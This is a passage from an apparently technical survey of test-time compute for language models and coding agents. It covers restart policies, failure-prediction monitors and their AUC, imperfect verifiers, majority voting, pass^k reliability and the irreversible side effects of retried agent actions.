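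Chen and colleagues compared their controller, which keeps the part of the chain before a suspected trap, with drawing four independent attempts and using a scoring model to pick the best. The controller scored 3.1 points higher with the 8-billion-parameter model, but 1.1 points lower with gpt-oss-120b.

*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) proves that clearing a coding agent's context before a retry always helps. But the proof assumes that a failed attempt left in the context lowers the next attempt's chance of success, which already implies the conclusion. The evidence for the assumption is one company's report that its agent solved 76.1 percent of issues at the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three. If the attempts had been independent and the issues equally hard, three attempts would have solved 98.6 percent. Yang also cites an agent that did start afresh each time. It solved 33.2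 percent at the first attempt and 49.5 percent within five, although the same calculation predicts 86.7 percent. Differences in difficulty between issues can therefore produce a large shortfall by themselves.

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* tests this directly. Wang and colleagues used a monitor to stop coding agents that seemed likely to fail. Some of the stopped agents then restarted from scratch, while others could inspect and reuse the old edits. The table shows results on 100 issues with five attempts each, using a monitor setting meant to stop about 10 percent of the attempts that would have succeeded.

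| Model | No restarts | Cold restart | Extra tokens | Restart with old edits available | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 50.8% | 12% | 52.2% | 37% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 67.2% | 18% | 69.8% | 30% |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 64.0% | 7% | 65.2% | 21% |

Cold restarts helped all three models, but only by 3 to 13 successes in 500 attempts (0.6 to 2.6 percentage points). Each new attempt also had a full budget instead of what remained of the old one. When the monitor stopped more attempts, the gains from cold restarts shrank to between 0.2 and 1.6 points.

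Much of the benefit disappeared because the monitor sometimes stopped attempts that would have succeeded. With Qwen3.6-27B, 36 percent of those attempts failed after a cold restart, compared with 15 percent when the agent could reuse its old edits.

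## Can early signs show which attempts to abandon?

A fixed cutoff restarts every unfinished attempt at the same point. A monitor is a program that reads each attempt as it runs and raises an alarm when failure looks likely, so that only the flagged attempts restart. Researchers usually judge a monitor by how accurately it predicts failure. But even an accurate alarm may not justify a restart, because the new attempt may fail too.

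### The value of an alarm

Jain and Vedam derive the value of an alarm that triggers a cold restart. For a given problem and point in an attempt, q is the chance that the attempt succeeds if it continues, and p is the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds with the remaining budget. The hit rate h is the chance of an alarm if the attempt would fail, and the false-alarm rate f is the chance of an alarm if it would succeed.

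A correct alarm raises the chance of success from 0 to p, while a false alarm lowers it from 1 to p. The average change is therefore

gain = (1 − q) × h × p − q × f × (1 − p).

The formula assumes that the fresh attempt is independent of the old one and that the monitor uses none of the budget.

Suppose q is 1/2 and the alarm is right 90 percent of the time, with h = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The gain is 0.5p − 0.05. The table compares this gain, in percentage points, with two alternatives.

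| Chance p that a fresh attempt succeeds | Restart every attempt | 90% accurate alarm | Perfect alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50 | −5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −40 | 0 | +5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +20 | +25 |
| 0.8 | +30 | +35 | +40 |

The same alarm loses 5 points when a fresh attempt can't succeed and gains 35 when a fresh attempt usually succeeds. But in the last row, restarting every attempt without a monitor already gains 30. Prediction adds most when p and q are close, because always continuing and always restarting then do about equally well.

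Rearranging the formula gives a simpler test. Let s be the chance that an attempt stopped by the alarm would have succeeded if it had continued. Then

gain = (share of attempts stopped) × (p − s).

In the example, the alarm stops half of the attempts and s is 0.1. If an alarm goes off at random, s equals q, and restarting helps only if p is larger than q.

In Jain and Vedam's experiments on SymPy issues, even a perfect alarm at call 16 would not have helped DeepSeek V4 Flash. Restarting then would leave 14 calls, and on the issues the model sometimes failed, none of its recorded attempts had passed within 14 calls.

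### Recognizing hard problems

The formula applies to one problem at a time. Suppose a model always solves five of ten problems and never solves the other five. A monitor that recognizes the five impossible problems predicts every failure. Putting the averages over all ten problems into the formula (q and p both 1/2, h = 1, f = 0) gives a predicted gain of 25 percentage points. The real gain is zero, because fresh attempts at the impossible problems fail too.

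The usual score for monitors hides this difficulty. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pooled AUC draws the two attempts from a whole collection, so they usually come from different problems. Within-problem AUC compares only attempts at the same problem. If λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem, then

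pooled AUC = λ × within-problem AUC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUC.

A monitor that uses only the problem gives every attempt at that problem the same score, so its within-problem AUC is exactly 0.5, however well it predicts which problems are hard. In a data set with one attempt per problem, λ is zero, so a high pooled AUC can't show that a monitor distinguishes between attempts at the same problem.

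*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two issues from Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each issue ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Scoring each attempt by its issue's success rate gives a pooled AUC of 0.90 but a within-problem AUC of 0.50. In the paper's large collections, more than 99.93 percent of the pairs of one successful and one failed attempt compared different issues or different models. Raising the within-problem AUC from 0.5 to a perfect 1 would therefore add less than 0.0004 to the pooled AUC.

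### Early signs in chains of thought

Several studies report that a reasoning model's internal state early in a chain of thought predicts whether its answer will be right. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut tested whether these predictions reflect something about the particular attempt or only about the problem.

In 2025, Joey David reported that a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, reached an AUC of 0.84 after only four tokens. Bulut reconstructed this probe using public data with 256 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems by a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The pooled AUC was 0.849, but the within-problem AUC was 0.496 (95 percent confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527) on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare. The within-problem AUC stayed at chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens.

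The pooled AUC also fell quickly, to 0.59 after 16 tokens and about 0.55 after 32, whereas a signal about how an attempt is going should become clearer as the attempt proceeds. According to Bulut, the internal state at first reflects the prompt, including the problem's difficulty, and this information fades as the model writes.

Problem difficulty alone is enough to produce the AUCs of 0.79 to 0.95 that studies of early signs report. Bulut scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 answers by the success rate of the other answers to the same problem. These scores used none of the reasoning text and gave a pooled AUC of 0.873.

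Probes did find some early differences between attempts at the same problem. When Bulut trained a new probe after removing the average differences between problems, its within-problem AUC reached 0.556 at 32 tokens. Separate probes for each problem found a strong signal on three of the 22, with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens, but these three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. On two of them, failed attempts were typically four to six times shorter than successful ones because the model sometimes answered without reasoning. An alarm would save few tokens on such short attempts, but it could warn a user without a verifier that a quick answer is suspect.

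Bulut also ran a test with a plan fixed in advance, on the two small models from the restart experiments. A baseline predicted success from the problem's difficulty rating, topic and wording, and the model used. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens, such as the model's uncertainty about each next token, raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.85. With only 33 test attempts, the confidence interval for the change ran from −0.05 to +0.17, which doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The reconstructed probe is much stronger evidence, although it covers only one small model, one subject and the beginning of each chain.

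### Early signs in coding agents

Coding agents should be easier to monitor, because their test runs and file edits are visible. Srinivasan and colleagues studied 147,002 recorded attempts at software issues, from four combinations of a model and an agent program. Attempts at the same issue usually had the same outcome. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between issues, was 0.71 to 0.82. A restart can help only when attempts at the same issue differ. In the largest collection, two attempts at the same issue had different outcomes only about 10 percent of the time, even though about half of all attempts succeeded.

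After 20,000 tokens, 88 percent of the active attempts in this collection had run a test and 33 percent had edited code, but the within-problem AUC was still about 0.50. The predictors included counts of the agent's actions, a model trained only on differences between attempts at the same issue, and a 0.6-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to read the transcript. The language model averaged 0.50, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 0.51. Prediction was no better on easy issues, where one might expect failures to come from avoidable early mistakes.

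The signal improved slowly as attempts went on. In the same collection, the AUC of the action counts was 0.52 at 30,000 tokens, 0.54 at 40,000 and 0.56 at 60,000, when only 23 percent of attempts were still running. Even after attempts had finished, the number of places that both the agent and the official fix had changed gave an AUC of only 0.62.

An AUC of 0.56 has little practical use. If the scores of successful and failed attempts follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm that wrongly flags 10 percent of successful attempts flags only 14 percent of failed ones. With p and q both 1/2, restarting on this alarm raises the success rate by about one percentage point. The gain disappears if p falls to 0.41, which could easily happen when the old attempt has used most of the budget.

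Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found chance-level prediction in the largest of these collections, but they used the same 67,074 attempts, so this is partly the same evidence. Their other data were more encouraging. For agents using older Llama-3 models, the within-problem AUC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after 20, by which point more than half of the attempts had ended. Across their data, prediction was better for weaker agents. They estimated from simulated monitors that stopping attempts after five turns solves more issues on a fixed budget only if the within-problem AUC is at least about 0.84 to 0.93. Real monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55 after five turns.

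### Testing the restarts

Srinivasan and colleagues then used the recorded attempts to simulate restarts. A learned policy stopped every attempt whose predicted chance of success at 20,000 tokens was below the median, and replaced it with another recorded attempt at the same issue. A random policy stopped the same share of attempts regardless of the predictions. Each stopped attempt and its replacement could use up to 75,000 tokens in total.

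| Agent and model | Continue | Learned restarts | Random restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

The learned policy beat random restarts in two settings, which is surprising if its predictions can't tell one attempt at an issue from another. To explain this, the researchers split the difference between the policies into two parts. For attempt i, let vᵢ be the expected result of restarting it minus the result of continuing, and let Dᵢ be the learned policy's chance of stopping it minus the random policy's. There are N attempts in total, of which nₜ are active attempts at issue t, and a bar marks an average over those nₜ attempts. Then

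learned − random = Σₜ (nₜ/N) × D̄ₜ × v̄ₜ + (1/N) × Σₜ Σᵢ (Dᵢ − D̄ₜ) × (vᵢ − v̄ₜ).

The first sum measures the effect of stopping more attempts at some issues than at others. The second measures the effect of picking the right attempts to stop within an issue, which is what a monitor is supposed to do. The next table gives both in percentage points.

| Agent and model | Learned minus random | Between issues | Within issues |
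|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | +1.98 | +1.75 | +0.24 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | +0.77 | +0.88 | −0.11 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | −0.46 | −0.49 | +0.04 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | −0.66 | −0.70 | +0.04 |

Nearly all of the difference is between issues. The learned policy mostly stops attempts at hard issues, where stopping loses few successes and a fresh attempt gains few. In the two Qwen3.5 settings, the successes it avoided losing outweighed those it failed to gain, but in the other two they did not.

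Continuing beat both policies in all four settings. Across 224 combinations of setting, budget, policy and threshold, continuing solved more issues with fewer tokens in 216 and tied in seven. In the remaining one, restarting had a solve rate 0.003 percentage points higher but used 376 more tokens per attempt.

The alarm formula explains this result. When a monitor can't tell attempts at an issue apart, the attempts it stops would have succeeded about as often as any others. Restarting them with a full budget changes nothing on average, and the learned and random policies did perform almost equally without a token limit. With a shared limit, the fresh attempt has fewer tokens and must explore the code again, so p is smaller than s and each restart lowers the expected success rate. At the two smallest budgets, 30,000 and 50,000 tokens, this outcome was almost inevitable because at least 91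 percent of attempts need more tokens than a restart would leave.

### A monitor that saved tokens and solved more issues

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* reports much better results. Wang and colleagues trained a monitor with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the issue and the agent's last eight steps. They trained it on final outcomes, tests of the unfinished code, and pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same issue. Attempts can last up to 100 steps, and from the 20th step onward the monitor can raise an alarm after several bad scores.

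They first used the monitor only to save tokens, with a threshold meant to stop about 5 percent of the attempts that would have succeeded. It saved 14.6 to 20.4 percent of the tokens across four models. A rule based only on the number of steps saved 10 to 12 percent, so more than half of the saving needed no reading of the transcript. There was also a cost in solved issues. For Qwen3.6-27B, the monitor stopped 67 of 500 attempts, of which 16 would have succeeded. Without restarts, that lowers the success rate from 66.6 to 63.4 percent in exchange for the 20.4 percent saving. (Stopping an attempt that has already succeeded has no such cost. *Termination Lag* (2026) measures when a coding agent's code is already correct, to find the most that this could save.)

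A monitor can save tokens this way even if it only recognizes hard issues, because abandoning a hopeless issue saves the tokens left in the budget for it. Srinivasan and colleagues object that an agent could then skip the issue before starting it. Wang and colleagues' monitor did use the agent's behavior. With a 15 percent false-alarm target, it caught 58 percent of Qwen3.6-27B's failures, but only 45 percent when they removed the recent steps from its input. However, an agent also behaves differently on hard issues, so this doesn't show that the monitor could tell failing attempts from successful ones at the same issue.

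Their restart experiments test that better. With a 25 percent false-alarm target, Qwen3.6-27B's success rate rose from 66.6 to 71.8 percent when the new attempt could reuse the old code edits, but only to 66.8 percent with a cold restart. The table converts the published rates into numbers of attempts out of 500 for each model.

| Model and false-alarm target | Attempts stopped | Would have succeeded | Succeeded after a cold restart | Succeeded with old edits available |
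|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 10% | 167 | 24 | 37 | 44 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 10% | 109 | 33 | 36 | 49 |
| Gemma4-31B, 10% | 109 | 31 | 40 | 46 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 25% | 239 | 60 | 68 | 79 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 25% | 194 | 80 | 81 | 106 |
| Gemma4-31B, 25% | 203 | 77 | 84 | 92 |

If the monitor could pick out the worse attempts at each issue, fresh attempts should succeed clearly more often than the stopped ones would have. For Qwen3.6-27B at the 25 percent target, the numbers are 81 for fresh attempts and 80 for stopped ones. The monitor stopped 68 percent of failures and 24 percent of successes, but it must have done this mostly by detecting hard issues. The other models had somewhat larger gaps between fresh and stopped attempts, especially at the stricter target, so the most confident alarms may contain some information about the attempt itself.

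### Whether the findings conflict

The two studies' results on cold restarts are closer than their headline findings. Srinivasan and colleagues found that cold restarts lose on a shared budget, and *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* found that they gain little even with a full new budget. The full budget keeps p close to the agent's normal success rate on the issue, but cold restarts raised Qwen3.6-27B's token count by 18 percent at the 25 percent target.

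The alarms also differ in timing. Srinivasan and colleagues made one decision per attempt, at 20,000 tokens, while the monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* could wait until the evidence was strong. Predictions improve later in an attempt, and waiting is less of a disadvantage if the restarted agent's budget doesn't depend on how much the old attempt used. Srinivasan and colleagues' version of the monitor also wasn't trained on intermediate test results. Their finding that it predicted no better than chance therefore doesn't rule out that a monitor could do better later in the attempt.

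What the restart keeps makes the largest difference. After the 194 alarms for Qwen3.6-27B, cold restarts rescued 23 attempts that would have failed but lost 22 that would have succeeded. Restarts with the old edits available rescued 33 and lost 7. The alarms were the same, so the improvement came from the recovery method. Access to the old edits made false alarms much less harmful, because an agent that was about to succeed could continue from its nearly finished fix.

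Some of this protection comes from letting the old attempt continue after an alarm until it has made its next edit and then gone five steps without another. When Wang and colleagues cut attempts off immediately, the share of false alarms that ended in failure rose from 9 to 19 percent. The delay and the use of old edits also raised the total token count by 44 percent. The advantage over a cold restart was statistically clear for Qwen3.6-27B and for the three models together, but not for either of the other two alone.

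The alarm formula doesn't cover this kind of restart, because the new attempt's chance of success depends on how good the old edits are. Jain and Vedam's reset failed, but it forced the agent to keep its edited files, so its failure doesn't contradict the gains here. Neither study tested whether the monitor's choice of attempts matters once edits are available. Testing that would require offering the same kind of restart to randomly chosen attempts.

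### Information that monitors miss

Unfinished attempts at the same issue can differ in their chance of success even when early signs predict it poorly. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured that chance directly. They rebuilt the state of a failed coding attempt at many points, let the agent continue repeatedly from each one, and counted how often it succeeded.

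The study began with eight attempts by Qwen3.6-27B at each of 150 issues. The model solved 77 issues every time, never solved 28, and solved only 21 between two and six times. The study examined 47 failed attempts from those 21 issues. The largest drop in the chance of success typically came 28 percent of the way through an attempt, and in 35 cases it came no later than the agent's first edit. The step where the drop occurred usually looked harmless, such as reading a file and settling on a wrong diagnosis. In one attempt, a search for a file led the agent to the wrong part of the code, and its chance of success fell from 28 percent to zero.

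Shen and colleagues calculated that an agent would raise its success rate on these issues from 44 to 57 percent by restarting once a fresh attempt was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than the current one. This assumes that the agent never restarts an attempt that is going to succeed, which no real monitor can guarantee. They also ran 240 real restarts from 30 of the failed attempts, using only the remaining budget, and 39 percent succeeded, compared with an estimated 26 percent for continuing. The 26 percent is probably a little low, because they chose the restart points partly for their low estimates. The restarts came after seven steps on average, so the new attempts still had almost all of the 100-step budget.

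Finding these moments took an average of 331 continuations per failed attempt, far more computation than a restart could save. Having a model read the transcript took much less, but it didn't work. Shen and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-6 Astra, to mark the first mistake in each complete transcript. At about two thirds of the marked steps they tested, the agent's chance of success had not dropped. Restarting at the marked steps would have lowered the success rate by 3 to 8 points, partly because the models also marked mistakes in attempts that succeeded. GPT-6 Astra marked a mistake in eight of ten successful attempts.

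## What do repeated attempts do to the reliability of answers?

In the experiments so far, researchers judged each attempt with tests or an answer key they trusted. Users often have a less reliable check, or none. Repeated attempts then also give wrong answers more chances to be accepted.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Let p be the chance that an attempt gives a right answer, m the chance that the verifier rejects a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability p(1 − m) and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − p)f. If the model makes independent attempts until the verifier accepts one, the accepted answer is right with probability

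p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts raise the chance that the verifier accepts something, but not the chance that an accepted answer is right.

Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 5 percent of wrong ones (p = 0.01, m = 0, f = 0.05).

| Attempts allowed | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | No answer |
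|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 10 | 8% | 38% | 54% |
| 50 | 16% | 79% | 5% |
| Unlimited | 17% | 83% | 0% |

A single attempt usually ends with no answer, so the user at least knows that the model failed. With unlimited attempts, the verifier always accepts an answer eventually, but that answer is wrong 83 percent of the time. On a problem that the model solves half the time, 95 percent of the answers the same verifier accepts are right.

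If f is zero, as it should be for a proof checker, every accepted answer is right and wrong rejections only cost extra attempts. Otherwise, acceptance makes an answer more likely to be right only if m + f is below 1. (Under the same condition, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, prove that their way of dividing attempts among many problems keeps its advantage.)

Real verifiers can have large error rates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports figures for a language model that judged answers to MATH-500 problems and for AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical solutions. The last three columns show the formula's results for these figures.

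| Verifier | m | f | Accepted answers right, p = 0.5 | Accepted answers right, p = 0.1 | Average attempts, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 16.2% | 33.6% | 71% | 22% | 2.6 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 39.2% | 2.0% | 97% | 77% | 12.7 |

The stricter verifier rejects many right answers, so it needs about five times as many attempts on the harder problem, but the answers it accepts are far more reliable. The two sets of error rates are not directly comparable. The wrong answers in the AceMath test were artificially corrupted solutions, which may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. The rate f also depends on the kind of wrong answer. According to the same survey, Llama-3-70B accepted answers that contained only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 80.6 percent of the time on average, while OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6 percent of the time.

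### When to stop and give no answer

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs C, and no answer is worth 0. If computation is free, one more attempt changes the expected value by

p(1 − m) − C(1 − p)f.

If p is known, the expected net benefit of another attempt has the same sign every time, so the model should either continue until the verifier accepts an answer or not start. A cap on attempts makes sense because p is usually unknown, and each rejection is evidence that the problem is hard.

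For example, suppose half of all problems are easy, with p = 0.5, and half are hard, with p = 0.01. The verifier is the same as before, and C = 4. An attempt has an expected value of 0.40 on an easy problem and −0.19 on a hard one. A first attempt is worthwhile, and so is a second if the verifier rejects the first. After two rejections, the chance that the problem is easy has fallen from 50 to 20 percent, so a third attempt has a negative expected value. The average score per problem is 0.11 with a cap of two attempts and −1.20 with unlimited attempts, which is much worse than never answering. If C is above about 6.8, even the first attempt has a negative expected value.

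Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in real programs. They sampled 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and used its original tests as the verifier. They then ran the accepted programs on a larger set of hidden tests to find which were wrong. One function was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

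With C = 4, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even when ignoring the computation used. At a high enough C, the best number of attempts was zero. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy problems early and the later acceptances came from hard ones. For some models this share rose slowly, which allowed a much higher cap when the penalty for errors was small. All these models are old, so the exact caps don't carry over to current ones.

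Weaker models also had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. Many of them could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt, even with unlimited attempts.

### Voting without a verifier

Without a verifier, the usual method is to sample several answers and return the most common one. This majority vote, also called self-consistency, can succeed even when most attempts are wrong, as long as the wrong answers differ from one another.

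Voting lowers accuracy if 40 percent of attempts are right and the other 60 percent all give the same wrong answer. A vote among five attempts is then right 32 percent of the time, and a vote among 25 only 15 percent. As the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, even if that answer is wrong.

Bay and Yearick (2026) measured this limit in *When More Sampling Hurts*, using 256 attempts at each MATH-500 problem by Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. A single attempt was right about 27 percent of the time. The vote's accuracy reached 45 percent after about 64 attempts and then barely changed, although at least one attempt was right on 88 percent of problems. The model was right more than half the time on only 20 percent of problems, so most of the vote's successes depended on wrong attempts giving different answers.

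Average accuracy can rise even when accuracy falls on many questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), a vote among 64 answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on GPQA's graduate-level science questions from 34.2 to 36.9 percent, but lowered accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions. Many of these losses were small, because they include questions where an already small chance of a right answer fell to almost zero. Agreement was also a poor sign of correctness. Even when Qwen's answers agreed most, the most common one was right only 52.5 percent of the time.

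That model doesn't write long chains of thought. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests the effect of reasoning by running two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, sampling eight answers per problem. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 38 to 51 percent.

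But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which a model was right in fewer than half of its attempts, from 37 to 14 percent on average. The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Althoubi tried seven ways of giving confident answers more weight, across eight models and five sets of problems, and none was reliably better than a plain vote.

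Different models can make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. The vote may have done worse than the best model partly because it weighted weaker models equally.

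### Preferring the shortest chain

Shorter attempts at the same problem are more often right, so length can help choose between answers. *First Finish Search* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) started four attempts in parallel, returned the first one to finish, and stopped the others. An attempt caught in a loop rarely finishes first, so this rule also filters out most loops. The table combines the paper's results on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

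| Model | One attempt | Vote among four | First of four to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 77% | 83% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59% | 67% | 67% |
| QwQ-32B | 72% | 80% | 75% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 72% | 82% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 28% | 37% | 28% |

The first answer beat a single attempt for every reasoning model, but it beat the vote only for DeepSeek-R1, by four problems out of 60. Its clearest advantage is that it used 21 to 32 percent fewer tokens than the vote for the reasoning models, and the user didn't have to wait for the slowest attempt.

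Hassid and colleagues combined the two methods by starting up to ten attempts, stopping the rest once three had finished, and taking a vote among those three. On competition mathematics, this was more accurate than an ordinary vote with the same number of thinking tokens at every budget they tested, and up to 33 percent faster. For DeepSeek-R1, accuracy was about four percentage points higher at 100,000 tokens per question. Taking only the first answer was better than voting at small budgets but worse at large ones for three of the four models.

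The method depends on incorrect attempts being longer, which isn't always true. On the hardest third of the GPQA questions, correct chains were on average at least as long as incorrect ones for all four models. A model can also answer quickly without reasoning, as happened on two of the problems in Bulut's study of early signs.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a model solves a problem 90 percent of the time, at least one of 20 attempts is almost certain to succeed, but all 20 succeed only 12 percent of the time.

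*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates pass^k and pass@k from m recorded attempts at each problem, of which c succeeded. Among all possible groups of k attempts drawn from the m, the share containing only successes is the estimate of pass^k, and one minus the share containing only failures is the estimate of pass@k. Both estimates are then averaged over problems.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had agents make 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim.

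| Model | Average success | All 20 attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points when success is measured on a single attempt, but by 30 points when a model must succeed on every attempt. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4 percent of the tasks at least once, so its results on most tasks vary between attempts. Similarly, coding agents' scores in *SWE Atlas* (2026) were two to three times as high when they had to succeed in at least one of three attempts as when they had to succeed in all three.

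Repeated attempts can make a model that succeeds only some of the time reliable if a good verifier checks its answers. With a perfect verifier and up to three independent attempts per task, the model that succeeds 90 percent of the time would complete a task 99.9 percent of the time, and 20 tasks in a row 98 percent of the time. Without a verifier, the user gets the average success rate and may not notice the failures. Many of the failed business attempts ended normally after valid actions, so neither the agent's final message nor its list of actions reliably revealed the failure.

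### Retrying one step at a time

A long solution can fail because of one bad step, and a cold restart then discards all the good steps. Checking and retrying each step separately avoids this, but the model builds on any wrong step that the verifier accepts.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyzed a procedure that tries each step up to R times and keeps the first result that passes. If all R tries fail, it abandons the whole task without an answer. Suppose that, as long as all earlier steps are right, the verifier rejects a try with probability at most ρ, and an accepted step is wrong with probability at most α. Then all N steps are right with probability at least

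[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N.

Raising the cap R makes running out of tries less likely but doesn't change α, just as more attempts didn't make accepted answers more reliable in the first formula.

In their invented example, N is 100, R is 12, ρ is 1/2 and α is 0.0002, which puts the bound above 95.6 percent. The cap allows 1,200 tries, but the procedure uses fewer than 200 on average, because each step it reaches takes fewer than two. If α is 0.01 instead, the bound is below 37 percent even with unlimited tries. To guarantee 95 percent reliability over 100 steps, α must be below about 0.0005. If half of the proposed steps are right and the verifier never rejects a right one, the verifier must accept no more than about one in every 2,000 wrong steps.

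The bound describes the worst case, in which the model never repairs a wrong step. Stricter checks lower α, but they may take more computation or raise the number of tries by rejecting more correct steps. Liu and colleagues didn't test the bound, because they retried whole answers instead of single steps and continued even when no answer passed the selection rule.

### Effects that outlast an attempt

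Abandoning a chain of thought doesn't affect the next attempt, which never sees the discarded text. But an agent may have edited files, sent an email or issued a refund before the restart, and deleting its conversation doesn't undo those actions. The next attempt then starts under different conditions, so it isn't an independent draw from the original starting point. For example, it may find a hotel room unavailable because the abandoned attempt booked it.

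Local files are easy to restore from a saved copy, but changes to outside services are harder to undo. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes AgentRewind, a system that returns an agent's context and workspace to an earlier point but treats calls to outside services as irreversible. When the agent resumes, the system replays the recorded results of those calls. Other systems use compensating actions, such as a refund that cancels a duplicate charge, but no such action can undo sending an email.

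Without such a record, a restored agent may write its request slightly differently, and the service will treat it as a new one. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), the agent can then pay twice or reuse a permission it had already used up. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey covers include any way to roll back an agent's state.

Even retrying a single action can cause duplicates if it's unclear whether the first try worked, for example after a lost connection. In the experiments in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), simply retrying often led agents to repeat actions that had already succeeded. Checking the state of the outside system before retrying reduced the duplicates in every setting tested. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examined recorded runs in which an action had partly taken effect, and about one in four continuations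 left something that violated the task. A cold restart could do worse, because the new attempt has no record of what the old one did.

The damage grows with the number of restarts. Suppose an agent completes a refund task in half of its attempts, and a fifth of its failed attempts issue the refund before failing. Restarting until success then involves an average of one failed attempt per completed task, so it produces one extra refund for every five completed tasks. A verifier that checks only whether the customer received the money would accept them all.

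Li and colleagues also check for unwanted changes and reset the database before every attempt. Qwen3.8-27B's 89.4 percent success rate within 20 attempts therefore depends on clean restarts, which a live booking or payment system may not allow.

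## How should compute be spread over many problems, and can the cost be forecast?

Many users have a list of problems, such as the open issues in a software project, and want as many solved as their budget allows. The order in which a model works through the list can matter more than how it handles any single problem. Suppose first that a perfect verifier checks every answer and that every attempt uses the same amount of compute.

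### Why pass@k follows a power law

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The hazard is a constant p per attempt, and each attempt is already a cold restart, so restarting that problem further cannot help.

A pool of problems behaves differently, because p varies from one problem to the next. If f(p) is the density of success rates in the pool, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts at each is

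1 − pass@k = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1.

This integral has the same form as the one for output lengths when stopping rates vary, and it gives a power law for the same reason. Suppose that f(p) is close to c × p^(α−1) for small p. If we substitute z = pk, then for large k the factor (1 − p)^k becomes approximately e^(−z), and the integral becomes

1 − pass@k ≈ c × k^(−α) × ∫ e^(−z) z^(α−1) dz = c × Γ(α) × k^(−α), for z from 0 to infinity.

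A smaller α means more very hard problems. Ten times as many attempts leave 46 percent of the unsolved problems still unsolved when α = 0.34, and 76 percent when α = 0.12.

If all success rates between 0 and 1 are equally common, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts at each is 1/(k + 1). The chance that the next attempt at an unsolved problem succeeds is 1/(k + 2). This chance falls from 50 percent at first to 8 percent after ten failures and 1 percent after a hundred, because the easy problems are solved first.

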